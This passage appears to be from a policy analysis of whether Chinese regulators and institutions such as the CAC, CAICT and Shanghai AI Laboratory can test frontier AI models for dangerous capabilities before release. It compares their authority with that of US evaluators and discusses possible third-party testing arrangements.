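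In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the data center, said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. These tests are simpler than finding out whether a model could help build a biological weapon. If the CAC's own technical staff think the simpler tests are missing, the CAC is unlikely to be secretly running a complete frontier program.

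CAICT has more testing experience. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, adding a section on frontier safety that covers models' self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It hasn't published results for most of these areas. In 2025 it published results only on false answers and the security of coding models, and the categories it announced for the first half of 2026 covered just part of the new benchmark. CAICT also keeps the models in its results anonymous, so a regulator couldn't use the published figures to hold back a particular model.

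Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest published record because of its frontier tests and risk thresholds, but it can't make a company hand over an unreleased model or delay a launch after a bad test result.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance. The network could bring experts together, but Asia Society notes that it doesn't test models itself, so companies couldn't submit models to it for testing.

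### How wide the gap is

Asia Society wrote its analysis for diplomats preparing talks between the United States and China, so it focuses on who could represent China on testing. Its argument also applies to the filing, but China has more authority over releases than the United States and mainly needs expertise. The CAC can already keep a public chatbot off the Chinese market. The American government's main evaluator, CAISI, works with developers by voluntary agreement and can't stop a release. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily provide up to 30 days of access before launch.

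Testing models for weapons risks requires secure facilities as well as expertise. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models under top-secret conditions since April 2024. Asia Society found no sign that China's technical institutions had similar links with biosecurity, cybersecurity and police bodies. Without such links, Shanghai AI Laboratory might be able to measure how well a model answers biology questions, but not check the most sensitive answers against classified information about weapons.

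WG9 narrows the gap a little by putting Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, CNCERT and a police research institute on one committee. Together they could write a test for the CAC to apply. But the committee doesn't examine models, so the CAC would still need skilled examiners.

The CAC could also commission the work, as some lawyers believe it already does for ordinary filing tests. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a similar arrangement to CCTV News, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. For frontier risk, the third party could be CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory. The NDRC's promise that departments will recognize each other's findings might make this easier, because CAICT answers to a ministry rather than to the CAC.

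Such an arrangement would need clear rules on who decides. Suppose CAICT found that a model gave dangerous help with a virus, while the company's own tests found nothing. The CAC would need to trust CAICT's result and have the power to demand more tests, and CAICT would need protection from its own ministry, which is responsible for promoting the industry. No published document settles these points.

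### Whether filing requires a frontier test

As of early December 2026, no published rule, standard or notice makes a frontier-risk test a condition of filing. If examiners already run such tests, they do so in private.
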